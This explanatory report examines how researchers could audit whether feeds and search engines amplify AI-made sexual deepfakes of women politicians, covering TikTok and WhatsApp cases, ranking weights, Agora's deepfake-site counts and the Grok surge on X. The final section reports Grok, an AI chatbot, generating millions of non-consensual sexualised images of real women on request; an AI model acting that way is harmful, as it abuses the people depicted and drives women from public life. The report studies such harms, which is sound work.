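# Auditing whether recommendation systems amplify AI-generated harassment of women in politics

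## What amplification means and how it is measured

Synthetic harassment is the abuse of a real person using AI-generated or AI-altered images, video or audio. Much of it is sexual, and women in politics are regular targets. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes higher volumes of sexualised attacks on women in visible political and public roles, designed to undermine their credibility and deter them from taking part. Some of this material reaches people directly from a sender, and some through a recommendation system, the software that selects and orders what a person sees in a feed, in search results or in suggestions. Amplification is the extra spread that such a system gives a post, beyond what the post would otherwise have had. An audit tries to measure that extra spread, and most of the difficulty is in estimating how far the post would otherwise have spread.

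### Two incidents

In January 2025 a TikTok account posted an AI-generated video that falsely showed Adanech Abiebie, the mayor of Addis Ababa, kissing a prominent political figure. According to the Kenyan newspaper Nation, the caption claimed that she owed her position to sexual relationships. More than 562,000 viewers had seen the material within hours, according to *When AI Becomes a Weapon*, an October 2025 case study by the A+ Alliance, a coalition that campaigns for inclusive algorithms. The city council unanimously reappointed Abiebie in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026).

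The A+ Alliance blames TikTok as well as the person who posted the fake. It says that viewers who shared the video or commented with laughing emojis sent positive signals to the recommendation system, which then showed the video to more people. The published evidence for this is thin, consisting of a viewer count, a reading of some comments and a general description of how feeds work. The alliance reports no test of TikTok's system and no comparison feed against which to judge amplification. It also does not break down the 562,000 viewers by how they found the video, whether through TikTok's ranked feed, a search, the account's own page or a friend's link.

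The alliance writes that 90% of viewers believed the false story, but Nation gives 90% as the share of the first 20 comments that supported it, or 18 comments. That doesn't show what viewers in general believed, because people who comment are a small, self-selected part of any audience, and a laughing emoji is poor evidence of belief.

Still, the claim is plausible. TikTok's main screen is a ranked feed, so the system very probably selected the video for many of the people who saw it. It is still unclear whether the video reached more people than it would have under some other way of ordering videos.

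Gráinne Seoige, an Irish broadcaster, stood for Fianna Fáil in Galway West in Ireland's 2024 general election. During the campaign, a fake pornographic image of her circulated on WhatsApp, a case of non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a person made or shared without their consent). People close to her told her about the image while she was canvassing daily. In a January 2026 television interview, covered in RTÉ's *Gráinne Seoige*, she said that police had asked people who held the image where it came from, and that some refused to say.

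WhatsApp has no feed that ranks posts in a group chat. Members see messages in the order they arrive, and an image spreads when people forward it. In her statement to an Irish parliamentary committee, Seoige put the number of shares at "hundreds, if not thousands", as quoted in The Journal's *Gráinne Seoige to tell TDs non-consensual sexual images could be 'abuse scandal'*. The size of the audience is still almost unknown, because a thousand shares could reach a thousand phones if each went to one friend, or fifty thousand if each went to a group of fifty. Seoige said in a video that WLR FM reported, "I don't know how many people saw it". An audit of recommendation systems would have found nothing here, because no recommendation system was involved. She told RTÉ that she would now be very reluctant to encourage a woman to stand for office.

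Newspapers and investigators often use "amplify" for what both people and software do, but the two need to be separated. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) traces a fake video of Mark Carney announcing car regulations. Fact-checkers debunked the video and it eventually came down, but influencers on TikTok kept repeating its claims to their followers. Millions of views accumulated, some from ranking and some from famous accounts with large followings, and the total doesn't show how many came from each.

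### From making an image to seeing it

A fake now takes seconds to make, but it has no audience until someone posts it to a social media platform or website, or shares it in a private chat, as in Seoige's case. Once it is online, people can copy and re-share it and search engines can index it faster than anyone can track it down, as Shultz points out in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*. Shultz is a researcher at the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that investigates online harms.

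What happens next on a platform depends on the platform. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, set out the sequence for TikTok:

1. Software scans the new video for known problems, such as offensive or illegal material.
2. If the video passes, TikTok shows it to a small number of users. The system knows nothing yet about how people respond to the video (engineers call this the cold start problem), and the small audience supplies the first data.
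3. With those data, a recommendation system decides whether the video suits a particular user.
4. A video that does well moves into larger pools of heavily promoted videos and gets many more views.

A view is one showing of one post to one person. It ends the path for that viewer, but the system uses the viewer's reaction as data for its next decision, so the path is a loop.

Scans miss some posts, partly because posters disguise their words. Code for Africa's *Ethiopia electoral information and political landscape* (2026), a report by a civic-technology network on the run-up to Ethiopia's June 2026 election, found protest posts on TikTok that replaced letters in sensitive words with digits and symbols. The A+ Alliance describes harassers using the same trick. Auditors who search only for the ordinary spellings will miss the same posts.

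Timing also matters. The A+ Alliance cites a Code for Africa finding that 80% of the engagement with this kind of online abuse comes within 48 hours. An auditor who hears of a deepfake on the news and starts recording feeds three days later will miss most of that engagement.

A platform can also have several recommender systems to audit. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six places where YouTube recommends content, including the homepage, the search page, the video that plays next and the short-video section, and describe each as a separate technical product. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, defines recommender systems broadly enough to cover search results as well as feeds. An audit that finds no amplification on a homepage doesn't show what appears when someone searches for a candidate's name.

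### How a ranking score works

Most large feeds use some form of engagement-based ranking: they order posts by the predicted chance that the viewer will like, reply to, share or keep watching them. For each post that a person might see, the system predicts the probability of each action, multiplies it by a weight that the company has set, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ might be the chance that this viewer will like this post, and w₁ the value the company places on a like. Posts with high scores go to the top. Real systems add filters and other adjustments, but the weighted sum is the core of the ranking.

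The weights in a ranking formula can strongly affect what users see. In 2016 Facebook added emoji reactions, including an angry face, to its like button, and it then counted each reaction five times as heavily as a like. Critics blamed this weighting for spreading misinformation and violent content. Facebook eventually reversed it, and Meßmer and Degeling write that users then received less problematic content.

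Suppose, for example, that a given viewer has a 10% chance of liking a candidate's campaign photo and a 1% chance of reacting to it with an emoji. The same viewer has a 3% chance of liking a fake that mocks the candidate, a 6% chance of reacting to it with an emoji (usually a laughing face) and a 1% chance of reporting it.

| Weights | Campaign photo | Mocking fake | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
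| Like 1, emoji reaction 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 | The photo |
| Like 1, emoji reaction 5 | 0.15 | 0.33 | The fake |
| Like 1, emoji reaction 5, report −20 | 0.15 | 0.13 | The photo |

The viewer's behaviour is identical in all three rows. Only the company's choice of weights changes, and with it the order of the feed.

Outrage and mockery do well under the middle set of weights because they produce the actions that score highly. The formula ignores why a person reacted, so it gives the same number to a laugh at a joke, a laugh at a woman in a fabricated video, and an angry reply from someone defending her. Mockery deserves particular attention because it looks so much like enjoyment. The Centre for Information Resilience's *The untold impacts of online abuse on Ethiopian women*, for which researchers annotated more than 17,000 YouTube and TikTok comments by hand, names mockery, harmful stereotypes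 and unchecked abuse among the things driving Ethiopian women out of public life.

The A+ Alliance puts engagement with controversial content about women and LGBTQ+ people 15–20% above a baseline, which it does not describe. If a platform sized each successive audience in proportion to the engagement of the last, a 20% advantage would compound to about two and a half times the reach after five rounds (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). Platforms do not publish their rules in enough detail to show whether this happens.

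Engagement is also far from a full explanation of reach. Code for Africa tracked an Egyptian news outlet's TikTok video about captured Ethiopian soldiers, which had 530 views and 56 interactions. Four days later, an account sympathetic to the Fano militia reposted it, and the repost collected 171,200 views and 3,935 interactions. Code for Africa describes the repost's engagement rate as significantly higher, but by its own figures the rate was lower. About 11% of views led to an interaction on the original, against 2.3% on the repost, which still got over 300 times the views. The account, its followers, the timing and the ranking system may each have contributed, but public view and interaction counts are not enough to separate their effects.

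### The amplification ratio

The amplification ratio is the number of views of a kind of content per million views in the ranked feed, divided by the same figure in the comparison feed. A ratio of 3 means the content makes up three times as large a share of views in the ranked feed as in the comparison feed. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means ranking reduces the content's share of views.

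The result depends heavily on the comparison feed. Suppose that synthetic harassment of politicians gets 60 views in every million in some platform's ranked feed. The other figures here are equally invented:

| Comparison feed | Views per million | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in time order, from accounts the person follows | 20 | 3.0 |
| The same ranking, with emoji reactions weighted like likes | 40 | 1.5 |
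| The country's most popular posts, without personal data | 75 | 0.8 |

All three ratios are correct, but each uses a different baseline. Few people follow accounts that post deepfakes of politicians, so a time-ordered feed of followed accounts contains little of the material, and almost any system that draws on the whole platform will appear to amplify it. A list of popular posts shows viral material to everybody, so personalised ranking appears to reduce exposure by comparison, because it doesn't show such posts to people who never respond to them. Changing one weight isolates the effect of a single design decision, which is probably the most useful comparison for an engineer and the least useful for a citizen who wants to know whether the feed as a whole does harm.

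A time-ordered feed isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever posts most often. In Cameroon, according to the A+ Alliance, 34 Facebook posts used identical text to mock Brenda Biya, the president's daughter, and collected 8.05 million views. A campaign of that kind could flood a time-ordered feed more easily than a ranked one that filters out duplicates.

The ratio also leaves out how long people stay. If the ranked feed keeps a person scrolling through 300 posts a day and the time-ordered feed only 200, a ratio of 3 when measured per million views becomes 4.5 when measured per person per day. An audit should therefore give both ratios.

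An audit should also give the prevalence, which is the share of all views that go to the content. Sixty views per million is 0.006%, which a company could truthfully call tiny. On a platform that delivers ten billion views a day, though, it comes to 600,000 daily views of fabricated abuse, 400,000 more than a time-ordered feed would deliver.

None of these figures exists for the Abiebie video. The A+ Alliance has a count of viewers, but calculating a ratio also requires the total number of views in the ranked feed over the same hours, and both numbers for a comparison feed as well.

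### Why counting images misleads

Researchers outside the companies can count fakes more easily than they can count viewers, and much of the available evidence consists of counts of fakes. Shultz used a custom search engine to check whether the names of about 2,200 parliamentarians in eight democracies came up on two dozen sites that host deepfakes. Counts like this identify the targets but do not measure how widely the fakes spread. Shultz writes that nobody can reasonably estimate the scale of the problem until platforms and web hosts cooperate.

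A small share of abusive images can account for most of the views. If 10,000 images are each seen once by 50 people, they get 500,000 views. If another 200 images get 20,000 views each, that is 4 million views, so 2% of the images account for 89% of the views. A platform that deleted the first 10,000 images could report that it had removed 98% of the abusive images it found, but total views would fall by only 11%.

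Four million views could mean four million people or 400,000 people who each saw the images ten times, and sources often switch between counting views and counting people. The A+ Alliance, for example, counts the 34 copied posts about Brenda Biya in views and the wider campaign of 92 posts in people reached, so readers cannot subtract one figure from the other. A small audience can also do great damage. Fifty views by a candidate's party colleagues and neighbours, roughly the membership of a local WhatsApp group, can hurt her more than fifty views by strangers in another country. Views measure what a recommendation system distributes, but they are a rough guide to how much a woman suffers.

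### Abuse about a politician and posts by her

An auditor also has to decide which posts to measure. Research on politics and ranking can measure whether a feed favours politicians' own posts, because their accounts are easy to list, but synthetic harassment comes from other people's accounts. A feed could show a minister's speeches to twice as many people as a time-ordered feed would and, in the same week, show a fake sexual video of her to ten times as many. Averaging the two figures, or treating the first as evidence about the second, would hide how much the feed amplified the abuse.

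An audit therefore has to sort posts by whom each one targets and what it does to her, with her own posts in a separate category. Some posts are hard to classify. A woman may post a screenshot of the fake to condemn it, a news report may include a blurred frame, or her own harmless post may carry abusive replies, so that people who open it see both.

Auditors need to define "harassment" with the same care. Code for Africa found AI-generated images that linked three women candidates to the Fano militia and presented them as unfit for office. An audit that looked only for nudity would miss them. Nation describes a Kenyan MP whose image and AI-generated voice appeared in a video promoting a bogus investment. The video uses her likeness to defraud the public and is harder to classify as abuse.

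### Kinds of audit

Meßmer and Degeling recommend that auditors study the platform, decide who should take part in the audit, and then turn a broad risk into a testable scenario. The scenario names the person affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider consequence. For example, in the last month of a campaign, a platform's main feed might show voters sexual deepfakes of a woman standing for parliament more often than a time-ordered feed would, leading her and others like her to withdraw. The auditor then chooses among five main ways of measuring the amplification.

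In a platform experiment, the company randomly assigns some users to a holdout group, whose feed doesn't use the ranking system, and compares what they see with what everyone else sees. Random assignment makes this the best evidence that ranking caused a difference. However, only the company can run the experiment, and the holdout group still sees posts that were written to do well under the ranking.

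Researchers can set up test accounts, also called sock puppets, that imitate users, and record what the platform recommends to them. They control every detail of these accounts, so they can give two accounts the same history and vary one thing between them. But a test account that watches mechanically may get a feed that no real person gets, and a few dozen accounts will seldom be shown content that makes up only 60 of every million views.

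In data donation, volunteers let researchers record what their feeds show them. The main advantage is that the feeds are real. But volunteers are rarely typical of all users, and without a comparison feed, their records show what they were exposed to, not whether the recommendation system amplified it.

A data interface lets researchers query a platform's records, usually for posts and their view counts. The DSA also lets regulators approve vetted researchers to receive non-public data. An interface can cover far more posts than volunteers or test accounts can, but view totals do not show which views came from ranking, and researchers depend on the company for accuracy. The company's data may be inaccurate. Shultz reports that his group and the publication Indicator found thousands of Facebook advertisements for apps that make fake nude images, with fictitious or unverifiable text in the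 legally required fields for who had paid and who benefited.

Finally, an auditor can inspect the code, including the weights in the ranking formula. This can show how the company has set the system to rank posts, for instance whether a laughing emoji counts for more than a like. The code alone cannot show what people saw, which also depends on a trained model's predictions and on what users posted that day.

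## Europe's parliamentarians on deepfake sites, 2026

In September and October 2026, Agora Digital Transformation, a Berlin think tank, published two audits of deepfake pornography in European politics. For each audit, researchers searched for a list of politicians' names on websites known for hosting such material and sorted the results. They used no platform's internal data.

### Searching for 5,872 names

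Shultz's September study is a much larger version of his eight-country pilot. Between 16 and 20 July 2026 he searched for 5,872 sitting members of the lower or single-chamber parliaments of all 27 EU countries, 94.4% of the total. Vacant seats account for part of the remainder. He also left out non-binary members, independents and members outside any party group, because there were too few for statistical analysis.

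The search covered 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or intrusive candid photographs of women in public life. Google lets anyone build a search engine that looks only at chosen sites. Shultz built eight, each covering 20 of the sites, and collected the results automatically. He downloaded no images and had no contact with the people who make or distribute them. Thirty-six of the sites returned at least one match.

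A match can be a coincidence, or a site might generate a page for any name someone types in. To check, Shultz ran 100 invented names through the same engines. Ninety-three returned nothing, which is good evidence that the sites do not generate pages indiscriminately. The other seven were the names of real adult performers. This matters because he found something for about the same share of women parliamentarians, and politicians have namesakes too. He counted only "valid" hits, so he presumably excluded namesakes, which is easy when a page shows a portrait but much harder when only a line in a search index remains.

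Saliou (2026), in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques*, reports that 138 female and nine male parliamentarians from 22 countries appeared on deepfake sites, or 7.3% of the women and 0.2% of the men.

### Where the figure of 33 comes from

Shultz's best-known result is that women parliamentarians are 33 times more likely than men to be "depicted in or be associated with" deepfake pornography. The 33 is an odds ratio, the odds for women divided by the odds for men, where odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 138 women are 7.3% of the women in the study, it covered about 1,890 women and about 3,980 men. The odds were then 138 to 1,752 (0.079) for women and 9 to 3,973 (0.0023) for men, a ratio of about 35.

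That raw ratio could mislead if women in parliament differ from men in some other way that attracts abuse, for instance by being younger. Shultz therefore used logistic regression, which in outline looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁(woman) + b₂(age) + b₃(migration background) + b₄(prominence) + b₅(political lean) + b₆(deepfake law)

Here p is the chance that the search finds a given member, and each b measures the effect of one factor with the others held fixed. Prominence means a current or former cabinet post or party leadership. Migration background is a crude measure, because software guessed it from the member's name. The adjusted odds ratio for women, e raised to the power b₁, is 33. The adjustment barely changed the odds ratio, so age, politics and the other factors explain almost none of the gap between women and men.

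Women are clearly the main targets, but the exact ratio is uncertain because it depends on only nine men. Had Shultz found 18 men, the ratio would have halved. A rough 95% confidence interval around the unadjusted ratio runs from about 18 to 68. He used Firth's correction, a version of the regression that counters the ordinary method's tendency to exaggerate effects when cases are rare, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few cases. Eight of the nine men appeared only in leftover search records for pages that could no longer be found.

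Among the women, cabinet ministers and party leaders were substantially more likely than their junior colleagues to appear on deepfake sites. In Shultz's pilot, seniority had been a weak predictor of who appeared. Legislators in countries with laws against sexual deepfakes appeared less often in the pilot, which suggested that such laws deter people, but the larger study found no such difference.

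Shultz attributes this to weak enforcement, which may be right, but his data can't show it. A search in July 2026 also finds images posted before a law existed, and Italy, for example, created its offence only in October 2025. Laws also vary by country, not by politician, so despite the thousands of names, the larger study can compare only 27 countries and the pilot only eight. Neither result is much evidence of whether the laws work.

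### "Depicted in" and "associated with"

Rochel (2026) reports in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* that only 38 of the 147 politicians in the September study had fake sexual images or videos of them online at the time. At least 37 of the 38 must have been women, because eight of the nine men in the study were not in this group. About one in 50 women parliamentarians therefore had such fakes online, compared with one in 14 when all the women in the study are counted. Shultz thought fewer than ten of the fakes still online might have been made with ordinary photo editing rather than AI, but he counted them anyway.

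In the October study, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, applied the method to all 720 Members of the European Parliament (MEPs). They searched 200 websites between 26 and 30 September and found 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament, and four men. They sorted the results into five categories:

| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image, live on a site | 8 |
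| A "gateway" page about the member, with links to image-making tools | 22 |
| A live page or forum request that names the member | 11 |
| A search record whose page can no longer be found | 37 |
| A search record from a site that authorities have shut down | 26 |

The rows add up to 104, about twice the number of members, because many fall into several categories. All eight members in the first row are women.

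The fourth row is the weakest evidence. Some of those pages may once have held a fake that somebody later deleted. Others, as Shultz and colleagues acknowledge, may never have held one, because sites sometimes use a politician's name to attract search traffic. The first three rows cover at most 41 different people, so at least nine of the 50 MEPs are in the study only because of the fourth row.

Eight is probably too low a count of MEPs who have ever been the subject of a fake. Authorities had shut down several large sites before the October search, which would have moved any fakes on them from the first row to the last. The number of women depicted in this way very likely lies between eight and 46.

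The October search covered 40 more sites, so the two studies don't show a rise over the summer, or that MEPs fare worse than national politicians. The two groups are also closer on the narrow measure than in the headline figures, with live fakes of about one in 35 women MEPs and one in 50 women in national parliaments.

Later accounts often missed the distinction between the two measures. ABC Color's *Una de cada seis eurodiputadas, afectadas por contenido pornográfico 'deepfake' en línea* (2026), in a Paraguayan newspaper, describes all 46 women and four men as appearing in fake pornographic images. Greens/EFA's *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page from a group in the European Parliament, describes the September result as "sexualised deepfakes of 147 politicians". The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told MEPs that 60 members had been targets, according to The Brussels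 Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026), ten more than Agora found on its widest definition. Tech Times UK's *EU Women Politicians Targeted by Sick AI 'Nudifier' Apps* (2026) correctly explains that exposure in these studies doesn't necessarily mean that an explicit fake was online.

### Gateway pages

The 22 MEPs in the second row are a different case. A gateway page looks rather like a news feed of politicians, with a biography, ordinary clothed photographs and sometimes links to the woman's social media accounts. Next to these is a link to a tool that makes sexual images. Several of the pages also rated women's bodies, according to Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026).

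An audit that counts fakes can miss these pages, because they may not contain any. A visitor can make an image and keep it on his phone or send it to a friend, leaving no post for a platform to rank or a researcher to find. The page still harms the woman it singles out, because it invites strangers to abuse her and can come up when someone searches for her name. Shultz and colleagues cite research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, in which 22% of the women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving political work altogether.

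The EU's ban on AI systems designed to make such images applies from 2 December 2026, and Shultz and colleagues want it to cover gateway pages as well. Rochel reports that 119 MEPs signed an open letter asking for proper enforcement of the ban.

### Search results that outlast a seizure

A search engine can show a deepfake site's pages to people who have never heard of the site, including an employer, a journalist or a voter who searched for a candidate's name. Shutting the site down doesn't automatically remove its pages from the results, because the search engine keeps its own index.

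Authorities seized a large deepfake site in June 2026. More than a month later, the search engines Shultz used still returned 47 records from it. The images were gone, but some records linked named people to the site. In late September, nearly four months after the seizure, records from the site still came up for ten MEPs.

Prosecutors in New York then seized 12 more domains under a court order, the Manhattan District Attorney announced on 14 September. According to *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026), the sites had turned the faces and bodies of 1,200 people into pornography. Eight of the 12 were on Agora's list, and Shultz wrote that their seizure eliminated the exposure of 19 national parliamentarians. His own October results suggest that this was too optimistic, because Google's index still returned records from the sites seized in New York for ten MEPs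 about two weeks after the announcement.

Tech Times UK reports that the researchers could find the 47 records only through the custom engines, not through an ordinary Google search. This matters for judging amplification because a custom engine that covers 20 sites puts a page at the top of its results when it has almost nothing else to show. In an ordinary search for a minister's name, the same page competes with news reports, official biographies and her own accounts. If it doesn't appear there, Google's ranking is keeping it from the public, and very few people will have seen it that way.

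Suppose, with invented numbers, that people search for a minister 50,000 times a month. A deepfake page among the first few results would get about 50,000 views of its title and link. On the fifth page of results, which perhaps one searcher in a thousand reaches, it would get 50. Agora's engines would return one hit in both cases. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would have to search for the names on ordinary Google, from several countries and without a personal search history, and record each result's position. Google could go further, since it logs how often it shows a link and how often people click it.

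The leftover search results can still do damage. A woman who searches for herself, or an opponent who knows what to look for, may find one and be reminded that the material existed. Under EU data protection law, victims must currently request removal one address and one person at a time. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every result for a domain as soon as authorities seize it. That seems sensible and would do little harm, because nobody has a legitimate reason to reach a dead page on a seized deepfake site.

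### The count for the US Congress in 2024

The method comes from an earlier count by Shultz's group, the American Sunlight Project. In December 2024 the group reported finding more than 35,000 items on deepfake sites concerning 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. Those 25 were about one in six congresswomen, the same share Agora later found in the European Parliament, although the two searches used different lists of sites.

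The figure of 35,000 is hard to interpret. The American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* refers to "instances" of deepfake pornography, while The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by ai generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) calls them "mentions". A mention could be a new image, a copy of an old one or a line of text with a name in it. The total averages about 1,350 for each of the 26 people targeted. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, repeats the project's finding that women were 70 times more likely than men to be victims, a ratio based on only one male victim.

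In 2024, most of the imagery came down quickly once the researchers told the members of Congress about it, before the US had a federal law with a removal deadline. Apparently at least some of these sites respond to complaints from members of Congress, though they might not respond to a private citizen.

### What a count of sites leaves out

Counts in Congress, in 27 national parliaments and in the European Parliament all found that the targets were overwhelmingly women. The victims in the European Parliament came from groups across the political spectrum. The counts measure what a determined person could find on a given day.

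But they are likely to miss a good deal of abuse. All of them cover only sitting members, which excludes candidates and women whom such abuse had already driven out of politics. Search engines can't index a fake that spreads through private messages, like the one of Gráinne Seoige. The search also excludes social media posts, including images that people made with Grok, the chatbot on X. Saliou mentions Emma Fourreau, a French MEP who complained in July 2026 that accounts belonging to political opponents had manipulated her image with AI. Agora's method would find such an image only if a copy reached one of the listed sites.

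This weakens one of the main claims in the October study, that most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites out of reach of the DSA's strongest duties. Shultz and colleagues searched only sites of that kind, so their results can't show how much abuse is elsewhere. They may well be right about where most of the images are, but not necessarily about where most people see them. If Adanech Abiebie had been an MEP, the fake video of her on TikTok would have added one name to Agora's table, and only if somebody had copied it to a listed site.

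## Grok's sexualised images on X, 2025 to 2026

Agora's searches covered specialist sites, so they missed images that people made with Grok and posted on X. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X at the time. Users can mention Grok's public X account in a post to ask a question or have it alter a picture. In the weeks around New Year 2026, that account posted huge numbers of sexualised images, most of them of women. Several teams soon counted the images, but nobody outside X appears to have counted how many people saw them, or how many saw them through X's recommendation system.

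### From Christmas Eve to 14 January

On 24 December 2025 Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images and videos, according to Harrison Dupré's (2026) timeline in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*. The person who posted the original didn't have to agree, or even know. Requests to undress women and girls rose sharply between 28 and 31 December. On the 31st Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand surged. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

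Most of this happened in replies. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies the person who called on Grok had not written the post above. At least a quarter of all the mentions asked for an image. The typical request was therefore made by someone else under a person's own post, and Grok answered in the same thread, where the person and her followers were likely to see the result. By contrast, a woman can appear on a deepfake site for years without knowing it.

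Musk's first comment, on 2 January, was a laughing emoji. The next day he wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ on the date). On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of sexual deepfakes still on Grok's website, including some of an American woman in elected office.

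### Three million images, or 1.8 million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that researches online abuse, produced the larger of the two best-known estimates. It took four steps:

1. It started from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and drew a random sample of 20,000.
2. It used an AI tool to pick out the sexualised ones. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, that meant a photorealistic image of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids.
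3. The tool flagged 12,995 images, or 65%, as the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* records.
4. It multiplied that share by the total and got 3,002,712, about 190 a minute for eleven days.

The margin of error from randomly sampling 20,000 images is only about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 31,000 images. Mistakes by the AI tool could affect the estimate more. If one in twenty of the flagged images was innocuous, the estimate would be 150,000 too high, but the corrected figure would still be well over two and a half million.

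The Times got its total of 4.4 million posts from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Its reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January. One model found images containing women, and the other judged whether an image was sexual. The reporters also checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

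For a third estimate, reported in Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed the account's output over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Total | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women and children | 3.0 million | 11,400 |
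| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 161,000 | 6,700 |

The gap between the first two rows is 1.2 million images. CCDH's two extra days explain little of it, because they add only about 200,000 images of all kinds. Excluding men from CCDH's total explains more. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people Grok showed in minimal clothing appeared to be women. Applying that share to CCDH's total gives 2.4 million, which closes half the gap. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* gives CCDH's own figure for women as almost two million, which would close most of it. The rest probably comes from CCDH's broad definition, which includes any photorealistic person in a swimsuit, and from the Times's deliberate caution.

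Estimates for small categories are much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That treats the middle of a range as a minimum. It also treats CCDH's definition, which includes ordinary swimwear, as a legal category.

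### Women politicians, and consent

Women in politics are another small category. CCDH identified Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, and Kamala Harris, the former US vice-president, among the public figures in the sexualised images it found. Press accounts of its findings give no number for politicians. Bouchaud found public figures in 6% of 20,000 Grok images. About a third of the roughly 350 people he identified were political figures, including Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, Anne Hidalgo, then mayor of Paris, and the French MEP Manon Aubry. He does not say whether the images of these three women were sexual. The people who appeared most often were men such as Donald Trump and Lionel Messi.

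Nobody knows how many of the three million images sexualised a woman in politics. A sample of 20,000 would give only a rough answer. If 20 of those images showed women politicians, the estimate for the whole period would be about 4,600, with a plausible range of 2,800 to 7,100. An auditor would do better to start from a list of names, as Agora did, and search all 4.6 million images for them. In June 2026 Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, sued the company behind Grok, alleging that people had used the tool to make fake sexualised images of her.

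CCDH said it did not analyse the original photographs or the requests, so it could not tell how many images were edits of real pictures and how many Grok had generated from text alone. It also could not tell whether an original was already sexualised, or whether the person shown had agreed. An image like Musk's bikini picture of himself would meet its definition. Its figure of three million sexualised images is therefore not a count of non-consensual intimate imagery, although some later accounts use it as one.

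Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, tried to count only non-consensual images. It found roughly one a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December, an estimate it called conservative, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. CCDH's rate was 190 times higher. Much of that difference must come from how much of Grok's output each group saw, since Copyleaks describes only an observed stream, so comparing the two rates doesn't show what share of the images lacked consent. Estimating that share would require taking a few thousand images at random and checking the post above each one to see whether the person who asked for the change was the person in the photograph. Bouchaud's finding about who calls on Grok makes it likely that they were usually different people.

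### Who saw the images

These teams all counted images, but no study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured how many views the images got or how viewers came across them. X shows a view count on most posts, so a team collecting Grok's posts in January could have added up the views, though not separated them by how viewers reached the posts. The closest the company came to giving a figure was a post on 6 January by Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, who wrote that a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in X's history. He didn't mention the images, and a record for the whole platform doesn't show how much of that engagement involved them.

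Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, into AI-generated sexual images, and that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok.

People could have met the images by several routes:

- **The thread.** Someone opens a woman's post and finds Grok's picture among the replies.
- **The recommended feed.** X's For You page shows Grok's reply, or somebody's repost of it, to people who follow none of those involved.
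- **Followed accounts.** The image turns up because the viewer follows Grok, the person who made the request, or someone who shared the result.
- **Search and profiles.** The viewer looks up a name, or scrolls through the pictures on Grok's own account.

Nearly all requests came in replies, so the images probably appeared mostly in threads. Most of the views could still have gone to a few images that large accounts reposted or that the For You page recommended.

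The thread is also hard to audit because it involves two posts, the woman's original photograph and Grok's reply. X's system might never recommend the reply but still recommend the photograph more widely as the abuse beneath it grew, and people who opened her post would then see both. An audit that measured only how widely the feed showed the fake would record no amplification.

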